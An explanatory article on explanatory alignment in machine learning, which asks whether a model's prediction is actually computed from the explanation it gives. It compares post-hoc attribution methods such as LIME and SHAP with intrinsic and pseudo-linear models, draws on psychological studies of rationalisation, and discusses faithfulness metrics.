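# Explanatory alignment: whether a trustworthy prediction needs an explanation that produced it

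## Predictions and the explanations given for them

Explanatory alignment is the requirement that a machine-learning model derive its prediction from the explanation given for it. An explanation that a person or program fitted to the prediction afterwards fails this requirement, even if it looks sensible. The idea comes from explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to make complicated models intelligible to their users.

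A predictive model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. For example, it might take a patient's record and return the probability of flu, or take a photograph and return the label "cat". Developers pick a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the predictions fit a set of examples with known answers. An input's features are the properties that describe it, such as a patient's age, a symptom, whether a certain word occurs in an email, or the brightness of a pixel.

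Some models are simple enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant,

ŷ = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the features and the w's are the weights. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum and see what each feature put into it. A neural network passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and then applies a non-linear function. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and as Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out, no human can follow the exact path from input to output.

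### Explaining a single prediction

An explanation can cover a whole model or a single prediction. An explanation of the whole model describes its average behaviour over a dataset, for instance that age matters more than blood pressure across all the patients in a hospital's files. An explanation of a single prediction covers why the model gave a particular patient a particular probability. The two can differ, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may have had no effect on that patient's prediction. The dispute about explanatory alignment is over single predictions.

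*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines "explaining a prediction" as presenting words or pictures that give a person a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. In its example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge before deciding whether to act. Such a list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature of the input a score for its part in one prediction. For a photograph, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap laid over the image.

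In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its weight times its value. Neural networks need a separate method for computing attributions, and LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are among the best known.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, needs nothing from the model except its predictions. Given a text, it deletes random selections of words; given an image, it greys out random patches. It runs the model on many such variants and then fits a small linear model to the answers, with more weight on the variants that stay close to the original. In symbols, it looks for the linear model g that minimises

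Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f is the model under study, z is a variant, z′ is the list of which words or patches remain in it, and π(z) shrinks as the variant moves away from the original. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short enough to read. The weights in g are the attributions.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. The method starts from the prediction expected when nothing is known about the input, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the expected prediction. The shift depends on the order, so a feature's score is its average shift over all possible orders. Suppose a model gives flu a probability of 0.10 on average. Learning of a fever raises this to 0.30, and then learning of a cough raises it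 to 0.60. In the other order, the cough raises it to 0.20 and the fever then raises it to 0.60. The fever gets (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 and the cough gets (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. Together with the starting 0.10, these scores add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a fixed way of representing missing features, no other additive scores have this property while also giving missing features zero and never lowering a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

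*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, a family of networks for images, and requires access to their internals. The layers of such a network produce grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method takes the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the score for a chosen class, say "dog", with respect to each map, which measures how much the score would change if the numbers in the map rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over a map gives that map's weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero. It is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, but it separates a cat from a dog in the same photograph, which earlier gradient methods did poorly.

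### Explanations from inside the model and after it

LIME and SHAP both produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the model has made its prediction. An intrinsic explanation is one the model itself computes while predicting, such as the products of weight and value in a linear model. Grad-CAM is slightly harder to classify because it uses values from inside the network. It belongs with the post-hoc methods because its gradients come from a backward pass that runs after the prediction and contributes nothing to it.

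The boundaries between the categories are blurry, as Molnar argues with the example of SHAP applied to a linear model with independent features. Each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average value. These scores are the model's own terms, each shifted by a constant, but a procedure that uses only the model's outputs can compute them.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) gives an example of why this difference matters. A neural network that detects cancer in medical images bases a prediction on an irrelevant artefact in the scan, but the post-hoc explanation highlights plausible tissue. Because the clinicians would have looked at the same tissue themselves, they trust the prediction for the wrong reasons. Even if the prediction is right, the network would fail on scans that lack the artefact, and the explanation gives nobody a reason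 to check.

The example is hypothetical, but models that rely on artefacts are fairly common. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the answer the model had to predict. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Molnar lists a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files and an image classifier that relied on text printed on the pictures. None of these flaws lowered the models' scores on test data, presumably because the test data contained the same artefacts.

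The other half of Lobet and Chiaromonte's example, in which the explanation hides the artefact, is harder to take for granted. Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite in a test. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, and some of the change could come from a second look, since the same students answered both times. Still, the post-hoc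 explanations exposed an artefact in this case. Lobet and Chiaromonte's example shows that an explanation could hide one, but not that explanations usually do. Post-hoc methods do have known weaknesses, however. For example, several attributions may fit the same behaviour when features are correlated.

### Rationalisation in people

Lobet and Chiaromonte call post-hoc explanations rationalisations, because they make a decision look reasonable without describing what produced it. People also rationalise their decisions, and the paper cites psychologists who have observed this.

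Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. Position made a large difference all the same, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one. Asked why they had chosen as they did, not one of them mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance, as though they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman. (Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident. They had been trying, without success, to influence the choice through the smell of the garments.)

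A second study in the same paper has a cleaner design because the experimenters controlled the cause. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, some chosen to steer later answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

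Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply a ready-made theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than recalling what went on in their heads. On this account, a report is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, but the person cannot tell when this is so. The evidence is slanted, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, because they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, though, that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking study, disputes the philosophical reading, arguing that sceptics about introspection have mistaken its target. According to the article, the shoppers did not know what caused their decision process, but they could still have known the process itself. Even if that is right, their stated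 reasons left out something that had influenced the choice, and this is the part of the result that carries over to models.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, collected reasons for choices that people had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some named features that only the substituted face had, so they cannot have described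 the original decision. Others fitted only the face the participant had really picked, and so preserved some trace of the true reason.

Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness, but newer evidence suggests that "blindness" is too strong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, moved the task to a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, 41 people judged pairs of photographs and saw a total of 328 swaps. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time but could pick out 84 per cent afterwards, and their pupils widened even at swaps they had not mentioned. This makes it likely that some of the 2005 participants also noticed swaps and kept quiet. It does not show how many, because the computer task had more swaps per person than the card trick and gave people five seconds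 to look at each picture. The finding that people fluently give false reasons still holds. Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and eight of those ten later said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

In both these people and a post-hoc method, a separate process produces the explanation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the decision. The parallel is loose, because the shoppers' answers, according to Nisbett and Wilson, came from a theory of what makes stockings good. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs and contain no theory of which tissue a radiologist would find plausible.

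### The term and the questions it raises

Corentin Lobet, of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and Francesca Chiaromonte, a statistician there and at Penn State University, introduced the term "explanatory alignment" in January 2026. They argue that designers can and should build AI systems that avoid the shortcuts psychologists find in human reasoning. They require that "explanations genuinely underlie predictions rather than rationalize them after the fact", and their formal definition specifies how close the explanation must be to the prediction. "Alignment" here is between an explanation and a prediction, whereas the word more often refers to whether an AI system shares human goals. *Explanation Alignment* (2024), a workshop paper on computer vision, uses a similar name for a different measure, the overall agreement between a model's explanations and human ones. The cancer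 detector could do very well on that measure even if its explanation played no part in the prediction.

The structural link that Lobet and Chiaromonte propose between explanation and prediction may not be enough to reveal the model's reason. A network could add up attribution scores to get its prediction after already computing the answer from parts of the image that the scores do not mark. The link may also be unnecessary, since LIME pointed to the snow despite having no part in the husky classifier's predictions.

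## The definition of explanatory alignment

Lobet and Chiaromonte define alignment by how a model arrives at its prediction. The model has to compute a set of attributions π(x) for the input x, and then obtain the prediction ŷ from them as

ŷ = g(π(x), z),

where z is a list of interpretable features of the input, with one attribution for each, and g is a simple function. (The π here has nothing to do with the closeness weights in the LIME formula, which happen to share the letter.) Their main choice for g is a weighted sum,

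ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + … + πₙ(x)zₙ,

where a is a constant, the intercept. An ordinary linear model has the same shape, but training fixes its weights once and for all, whereas these weights depend on x. A model of this kind is pseudo-linear. It works out fresh weights for every input, and it can use a neural network of any size to do so.

The input x and the features z can be the same numbers, as when a network reads the pixels of a photograph and gives each pixel a weight. They can also differ, because the features have to make sense to a person, while the input only has to support good predictions. A network could read a raw sound recording and put its weights on a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. Another could read a DNA sequence and weight the known motifs in it, short patterns that biologists recognise.

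### A score worked by hand

Suppose a spam filter's explanations use three features of an email: the number of links, the number of times the recipient has replied to the sender, and the number of attachments. A high score means spam. For one email, the features are z = (2, 3, 1), the network computes the weights π = (0.5, −1, 2), and the intercept is 0.5.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
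|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Earlier replies | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Attachments | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The contributions cancel out, so the score equals the intercept, 0.5. The usual formula for converting a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives a 62 per cent chance of spam.

Lobet and Chiaromonte use the word "attributions" for the weights, while many other writers use it for the contributions. The choice matters because a reader who saw only the weights in the table would misjudge which feature had the largest effect. Attachments have the largest weight, but the earlier replies moved the score the most.

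The table is also a poor guide to how the score would change if the email were different. If the weights stayed fixed, removing the attachment would lower the score by 2, to −1.5, and the chance of spam to 18 per cent. But a pseudo-linear filter computes new weights for the changed email. If these were (1, −1, 2), the score would be 0.5 + 2 − 3 + 0 = −0.5, or a 38 per cent chance of spam, so removing the attachment would lower the score by only 1. The contribution of 2 is therefore correct for the original sum but does not predict the effect of removing the attachment. Alignment is a claim about how the model computed this one score, and the formula does not extend that claim to other inputs.

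### What each condition excludes

The definition requires an explanation's attributions to be intrinsic, to immediately precede the prediction, and to apply to interpretable features.

The requirement that attributions be intrinsic excludes LIME and SHAP. Even if LIME, run on the spam filter, returned the correct weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, its explanation would fail because the filter did not use LIME's output to compute its score. Lobet and Chiaromonte think such a match is unlikely, since with correlated features many sets of weights fit equally well and at most one of them is the set the filter used. They also argue that most models have no intrinsic attributions for an outside procedure to find. This second argument assumes that LIME is meant to recover the model's own attributions. LIME fits the model's behaviour near an input, which it can do even if the model has no intrinsic attributions.

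Immediate precedence means that only a simple operation stands between the explanation and the prediction. It excludes explanations that the model computes but doesn't use to make the prediction. For example, a network might read a chest X-ray and then split into two branches, one producing a diagnosis and the other a heatmap. Deleting the heatmap branch would leave every diagnosis the same. Lobet and Chiaromonte regard explanations produced in parallel with the prediction as rationalisations, just like post-hoc ones.

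Gradient maps such as Grad-CAM fail for a similar reason. Lobet and Chiaromonte count them as intrinsic, since they come from the model's own internals, but object that the model does not use them to make its prediction. For example, for the function f(x) = x² at x = 3, the prediction is 9, the gradient is 6, and the gradient times the input is 18. Both 6 and 18 describe the function near 3, but the function does not use either to compute 9. The objection applies only where the function is nonlinear. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, so the gradient map is the same list of numbers as the aligned explanation.

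Immediate precedence also excludes explanations that come before the prediction but too far from it. For example, a network might score every word in a film review, multiply each word's internal representation by its score, and pass the result through ten more layers. The scores influence the prediction, but a reader who knows them still cannot tell how they led to it, because the ten layers in between are unreadable. Lobet and Chiaromonte find such methods more promising than parallel ones, and say that their value depends on how close the explanation is to the prediction.

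Without the demand for interpretable features, nearly every neural network would pass. The last layer of an ordinary network is often a plain weighted sum,

ŷ = a + w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x).

The model computes the weights itself during training, and its prediction is just the sum of the weighted terms. The h's are hard to interpret because they are internal quantities that the network learned, and nobody knows what the two-hundredth one measures. Sokol and Vogt (2023) give a similar example in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. A linear model with very few weights is about as transparent as a model can be, but it stops being interpretable when its features are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces by compressing a text or an image.

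### Which models are readable

Alignment is a property of an explanation, and readability is the corresponding property of a model. A model is readable if one can write it as ŷ = g(π(x), z), with intrinsic attributions, interpretable features and a simple g. Every prediction from a readable model comes with an aligned explanation.

Linear models are the standard case, and Lobet and Chiaromonte use them as the pattern for the rest. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can interpret linear models. The features are tied to observations, such as measurements. Each weight gives the size and direction of its feature's effect. And because the model adds up the terms, the features' effects stay separate. Any one of these properties can fail without the others, for instance when a linear model uses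 features that nobody understands.

Decision trees take a little more work to fit into the formula. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions ("More than one link? Any earlier replies?") and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. One can treat each leaf as a rule, with a feature that equals 1 if the email satisfies every question on the way to the leaf and 0 otherwise. The tree's prediction is then

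ŷ = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₘzₘ,

where the v's are the values at the leaves, and exactly one of the z's equals 1. A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, and each rule joins at most three conditions. Such a tree is readable. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million leaves. The formula has not changed, and the operation is still the simplest one imaginable, since it picks out one number. What has changed is the features, because few people can take in a rule made of twenty conditions as a single property of an email.

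Sokol and Vogt describe large trees as transparent but not understandable, since every part can be inspected but nobody can grasp the whole. A single prediction should be easier to understand. One email follows one path, so its explanation has twenty conditions, and the other million leaves do not matter. Reading twenty conditions is tedious but possible, and some may be redundant, as when a check for more than one link is followed by a check for more than three.

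A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and averages their predictions. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the individual trees reasonably readable and the forest painstaking to read. With 500 trees, each ten questions deep, a single prediction is the average of 500 leaf values that rest on up to 5,000 answers. Averaging linear models doesn't make them harder to read, because the average of 500 linear models on the same features is one linear model with averaged weights, no longer than any of the originals. The same is true of pseudo-linear models.

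RuleFit is meant to turn a collection of trees into a model a person can read. It converts the paths through the trees into if-then rules, adds the original features, and fits a linear model to all of them with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The result has the readable form, with the remaining rules as features. It passes if a dozen short rules remain, but fails if several hundred do, for the same reason the forest fails. Overlapping rules also make the model harder to read. If the number of links appears in four rules with different weights, the reader has to add up those weights to learn how the links affected the prediction.

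Concept-based models first predict human-level concepts, then use them to predict the answer. A model for recognising birds might estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then add up weighted concept scores to choose a species. Lobet and Chiaromonte grant that the attributions in such a model can come directly before the prediction, but they object that the network learns its concepts and that deciding what each learned feature stands for is subjective. They object to self-explaining neural networks, an earlier pseudo-linear design that often learns its own concepts, for the same reason. The objection is strong when people name a learned feature after training. It is weaker when people labelled the wing colours in the training data beforehand, because anyone can then check the concept against fresh labels. Even then, the score for "wing colour" may carry other information about the bird,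 so a good match with the labels does not show that the score represents only wing colour.

### The January and May versions

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, also required explanations to be complete and "ex-ante", meaning they come before the prediction. The May 2026 revision defines alignment by the three conditions above and drops these two as separate requirements, though the change is smaller than it looks.

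The new condition is stricter than the old one because it requires the explanation to come immediately before the prediction, rather than anywhere before it. The word scores in the film-review network are ex-ante, but they don't help the reader because ten layers separate them from the prediction. If order were all that mattered, any early layer with readable labels would qualify.

As for completeness, the formula already seems to cover it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, describe a complete explanation as one that is sufficient to determine the model's prediction. In ŷ = g(π(x), z) the prediction depends on the attributions, the features and nothing else. An incomplete explanation would need an extra term,

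ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + … + πₙ(x)zₙ + r(x),

where r is some further network that the explanation leaves out. In the email example the three contributions cancel, so r could decide every borderline case while the table looked perfectly innocent. The formula rules this out, provided that the intercept is a true constant. If a developer let the intercept vary with the input, it would be r(x) under another name. In the May version the intercept is one learned number for the whole model.

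Dropping the word still has a small drawback, because readers of the May conditions have to notice that the equals sign rules out a leftover term, whereas the January conditions would have prompted them to look for one.

### How simple the last step must be

Lobet and Chiaromonte require g to be simple and do not draw a line. A sum is clearly simple and ten layers are clearly not, but what about a product of two features, or the larger of two contributions? Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had given a tighter definition eight years earlier. In their version the prediction is

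f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)),

where the θ's are weights that depend on the input and the h's are interpretable features. They require g to be additively separable, so that it treats each term on its own and adds up the results, and it must never fall when one of the terms rises. This answers both questions. Multiplying two features together and taking the larger of two contributions both break the rule, because the effect of one term then depends on another. They also want k, the number of features, to be small.

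Their remaining condition has no counterpart in the definition of alignment. The weights have to be stable, which means that similar inputs should get similar weights. Formally, for every input x₀ there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for every x closer to x₀ than δ. In words, when the features change a little, the weights may change by at most L times as much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say why they want this: a weighted sum whose weights can be any function of the input is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) passes the same judgement on the unrestricted formula.

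A short calculation shows that they are right. Take any black box F, and any email with at least one link. Set the intercept to zero, the weight on links to F(x)/z₁, and all other weights to zero. The weighted sum is then

(F(x)/z₁) · z₁ = F(x),

which is whatever the black box said. If F gives the email from the table a score of 0.5, the weights are (0.25, 0, 0), and the explanation puts the whole score down to two links. F may have looked only at the sender's name. Still, the model computed the weights itself, a simple sum turns them into the prediction, and the number of links is as interpretable as a feature can be. The explanation meets all three conditions. Lobet and Chiaromonte do not deny that such things can happen. They say that aligned explanations are of no use when they highlight spurious or random-looking signals, and they add further criteria to catch these. But it does mean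 that the readable form, taken alone, puts almost no limit on what goes on inside the model.

Stability would help against this trick, but the condition as written excludes very little. The number L can be as large as one likes and can differ from input to input, and when the features are the raw inputs, the functions that common neural networks compute satisfy the condition automatically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method promotes stability mainly through a penalty during training. The penalty grows with the gap between the weights and the gradient of the prediction, so training brings the weights closer to the effect of a small change in the input. For the email in the table, this would bring the contribution of the attachment closer to the effect of removing it. The developer chooses how much the penalty counts against accuracy, and therefore how stable the model becomes.

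### Who decides that a feature is interpretable

In the models that Lobet and Chiaromonte propose, the user chooses interpretable features to suit the application. This is sensible, but it leaves open what the user should check, because "interpretable" can mean that people know what a feature measures or that they can reason with it. Pixels are more interpretable than any learned concept in the first sense, since everyone knows what a pixel's brightness measures. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that people rarely think in pixels. Someone reading a handwritten digit looks at strokes, and a doctor judging a tumour looks at how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is. A doctor given a heatmap over pixels still has to finish the interpretation by eye. Lobet and Chiaromonte's case against learned concepts rests on the first sense, and they use pixels as features in their image experiments.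 A hospital that cares about the second sense could reasonably prefer a well-checked measure of ruggedness, even though a network computed it.

One answer is to write the user into the definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function m interpretable to a user h if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x, where τ translates the model's terms into the user's. There are two routes from an input to an answer. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user work out the answer. The function is interpretable to that user if both routes always end in the same place.

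A pseudo-linear network does badly on this test. Someone who learns that an email has two links, three earlier replies and one attachment cannot predict the filter's answer, because a neural network produces the weights for that email. Once the network has supplied the weights, the same person can check the sum. Lobet and Chiaromonte's definition requires only that the person can check the sum. Barbiero and colleagues require that the person can predict the answer, which is much harder to achieve, though an ordinary linear model with a few features allows it. Both can fairly be called understanding a model, but evidence for one should not be taken as evidence for the other.

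The 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues adds the condition that the model must belong to a family that the user can reason about. If a user can reason only in linear terms, the model has to be linear. This gives "simple" a definite meaning for each user, but the framework takes as given what each user can reason about. Finding this out for a radiologist or a loan applicant is a task for psychology.

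The limited evidence suggests that designers should not trust their own impression of whether a model is self-explanatory. Sokol and Vogt cite work by Bell and colleagues (2022), who showed people a drawing of a decision tree and asked which feature was the most important. People tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily right. A small tree is about as readable as models get, and its designer would probably have called it self-explanatory. Sokol and Vogt also cite the old finding that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in short-term memory. This is only a rough limit on the number of features, since people learn with practice to treat several items as one. For example, a radiologist may recognize a single familiar pattern in nine facts that seem unrelated to a patient.

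### Whether alignment comes in degrees

Lobet and Chiaromonte mostly write as if an explanation is either aligned or misaligned. This works fairly well for the intrinsic condition, since an engineer can usually tell from the code whether the model produces the attributions itself or an outside procedure estimates them, though gradient maps are a borderline case. The other two conditions are matters of degree. Ten layers between explanation and prediction are worse than two, and two are worse than a sum. Similarly, a rule with three conditions is easier to follow than one with twenty. Lobet and Chiaromonte themselves allow for degrees when they write about "reasonably readable" trees and about closeness to the prediction.

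Others openly treat interpretability as a matter of degree. Sokol and Vogt place models on a spectrum of opaqueness and expect different observers to place the same model differently. Barbiero and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, count a function as partly interpretable if the user's answers match the model's on some of the inputs. They add that any function is in principle interpretable, given a suitable translation and a capable enough user. Confirming a match on every input is infeasible even for an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, because one would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. In practice one would have to test a sample. (Barbiero and colleagues say that 2¹⁰⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is smaller by about fifty orders of magnitude.)

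Some measures of the explanation itself take less work. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, lists two that suit readable models: the number of non-zero weights, and how far the model is from a plain linear model, judged by how much its weights vary from input to input. The two can give different results. The black box that hides behind the number of links has a single non-zero weight, so it is as simple as an explanation can get by the first measure, but it does badly on the second because that weight swings with every change in F. A ranking of readable models should therefore report at least these two measures and say which users are supposed to find the features interpretable.

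## How alignment differs from faithfulness and plausibility

Before anyone spoke of explanatory alignment, researchers judged explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility, and often confused the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on human-written explanations. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, since the training rewards that, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier did.

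Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations with a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and the decision has legal consequences. An unfaithful explanation may be worst when it is plausible, because an implausible one would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

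Whether explanations help people is a poor measure of faithfulness, because unfaithful explanations can help too. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the words the model used. A real system would lack information about which of its answers were wrong, but even a weak tendency for nicer-looking explanations to accompany correct answers would have some of the same effect.

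They also rule out human judgements of faithfulness, arguing that anyone able to make them would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained their husky classifier to rely on snow and could therefore check whether LIME detected this. Outside such staged cases, though, people mostly compare an explanation with what they expected, which measures plausibility.

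*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People ask for an explanation to understand a decision, but a system built for plausibility is designed to persuade them. When the model is wrong, that persuasion makes an innocent mistake more like a lie.

The more plausible of two explanations can also score lower on faithfulness. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They compared LIME with attention weights, which control how much each word's internal representation counts in a network. Attention agreed better with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but LIME did better on all seven by two measures of faithfulness. On film reviews, the agreement scores were 0.42 for attention,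 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores, where 1 is perfect. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention.

This result counts against the view that an explanation from inside the model must be more faithful, since the attention weights help produce the prediction and LIME does not. Some of LIME's advantage may come from the test, which deletes words, as LIME itself does. The result is still compatible with the case for alignment, which requires interpretable features. The attention weights don't meet that requirement, because they apply to representations in which the network has already mixed each word with the words around it. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this mixing is also probably why attention weights are not generally faithful.

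### Construction and behaviour

Alignment depends on how engineers built the model, so someone with the code can largely check it. Faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can read a neural network's reasoning directly. Researchers usually test it by changing the input and seeing whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies it should.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures of this kind. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to an explanation that names a set R of features, such as a few words:

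sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here s is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input x. If the named words are enough for the prediction, keeping only those words barely lowers the probability, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite the name. If the prediction depends on the named words, removing them lowers the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good.

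Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to an explanation that gives every feature a score. Writing φ for the list of scores and I for a random change to the input,

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and sums the results, giving the drop in s that the explanation predicts. The actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I), and E is the average over the random changes. Lower values are better, and zero means the explanation predicts every tested change exactly.

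Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the review contains the words "superb" and "moving". Removing either word leaves the probability at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. No other word affects the prediction.

| Words named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| "moving" | 0 | 0 |
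| both | 0 | 0.8 |
| some other word | 0.8 | 0 |

An explanation that names only "superb" gets a perfect score on sufficiency and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "superb" is enough for the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on it, since "moving" would have been enough too. With infidelity, the best explanation depends on which deletions are averaged. If the test deletes one word at a time, s never drops, and the best explanation gives both words a score of zero. If the test also deletes the two words together, and weights the three deletions equally, the best explanation gives each word a score of about 0.27.

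None of these measures can detect alignment. For example, suppose three pseudo-linear models each have an intercept of 0.1 and two features, "superb" and "moving", which are 1 if the word is present in a review and 0 if it is absent. When both words are present, model A gives each a weight of 0.4, model B gives "superb" 0.8 and "moving" 0, and model C gives "superb" 0 and "moving" 0.8. When only one of the words is present, all three models give it 0.8. The models return the same probability for every review, so an explanation gets the same sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity scores whichever model it describes. But when both words are present, each model has a different aligned explanation. Model B's contains only "superb" and gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, even though it describes exactly how the model computed its answer.

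### Assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they state but do not defend. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same behaviour must be unfaithful. Reading off the weights of models A, B and C gives different explanations for the same behaviour, so aligned explanations would be unfaithful. It seems better to give up the assumption, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. A description of one method would be false of the other program.

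Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The same idea motivates Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability condition. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), a paper on how well people understand explanations, gives a counterexample. Two inputs that differ only in the feature at the root of a decision tree go down different branches, so correct explanations of the two predictions should differ, even if both branches end in the same answer.

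The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption justifies deleting words in order of importance, but it doesn't hold for the film review, where "superb" makes a difference only if "moving" is missing.

Alignment needs none of these assumptions, but it covers less of the model. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most correct explanation of a prediction is the full trace of the computation, which is arguably also the least understandable. An aligned explanation is only the last step of that trace, so it is short and exactly true but leaves out everything that produced the weights. For example, if the black box that the spam filter hid behind the number of links used only the sender's name, cutting the links from two to one would leave the score unchanged, because the weight on links would double.

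Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to test explanations from "inherently interpretable" models in the same way as post-hoc ones. Given the spam filter example, this seems to be good advice for aligned explanations too. In select-predict models, one part selects a piece of the text and a second part predicts from that piece alone. DeYoung and colleagues, by contrast, treated the selected text as faithful by construction and measured only how well it agreed with the human markings.

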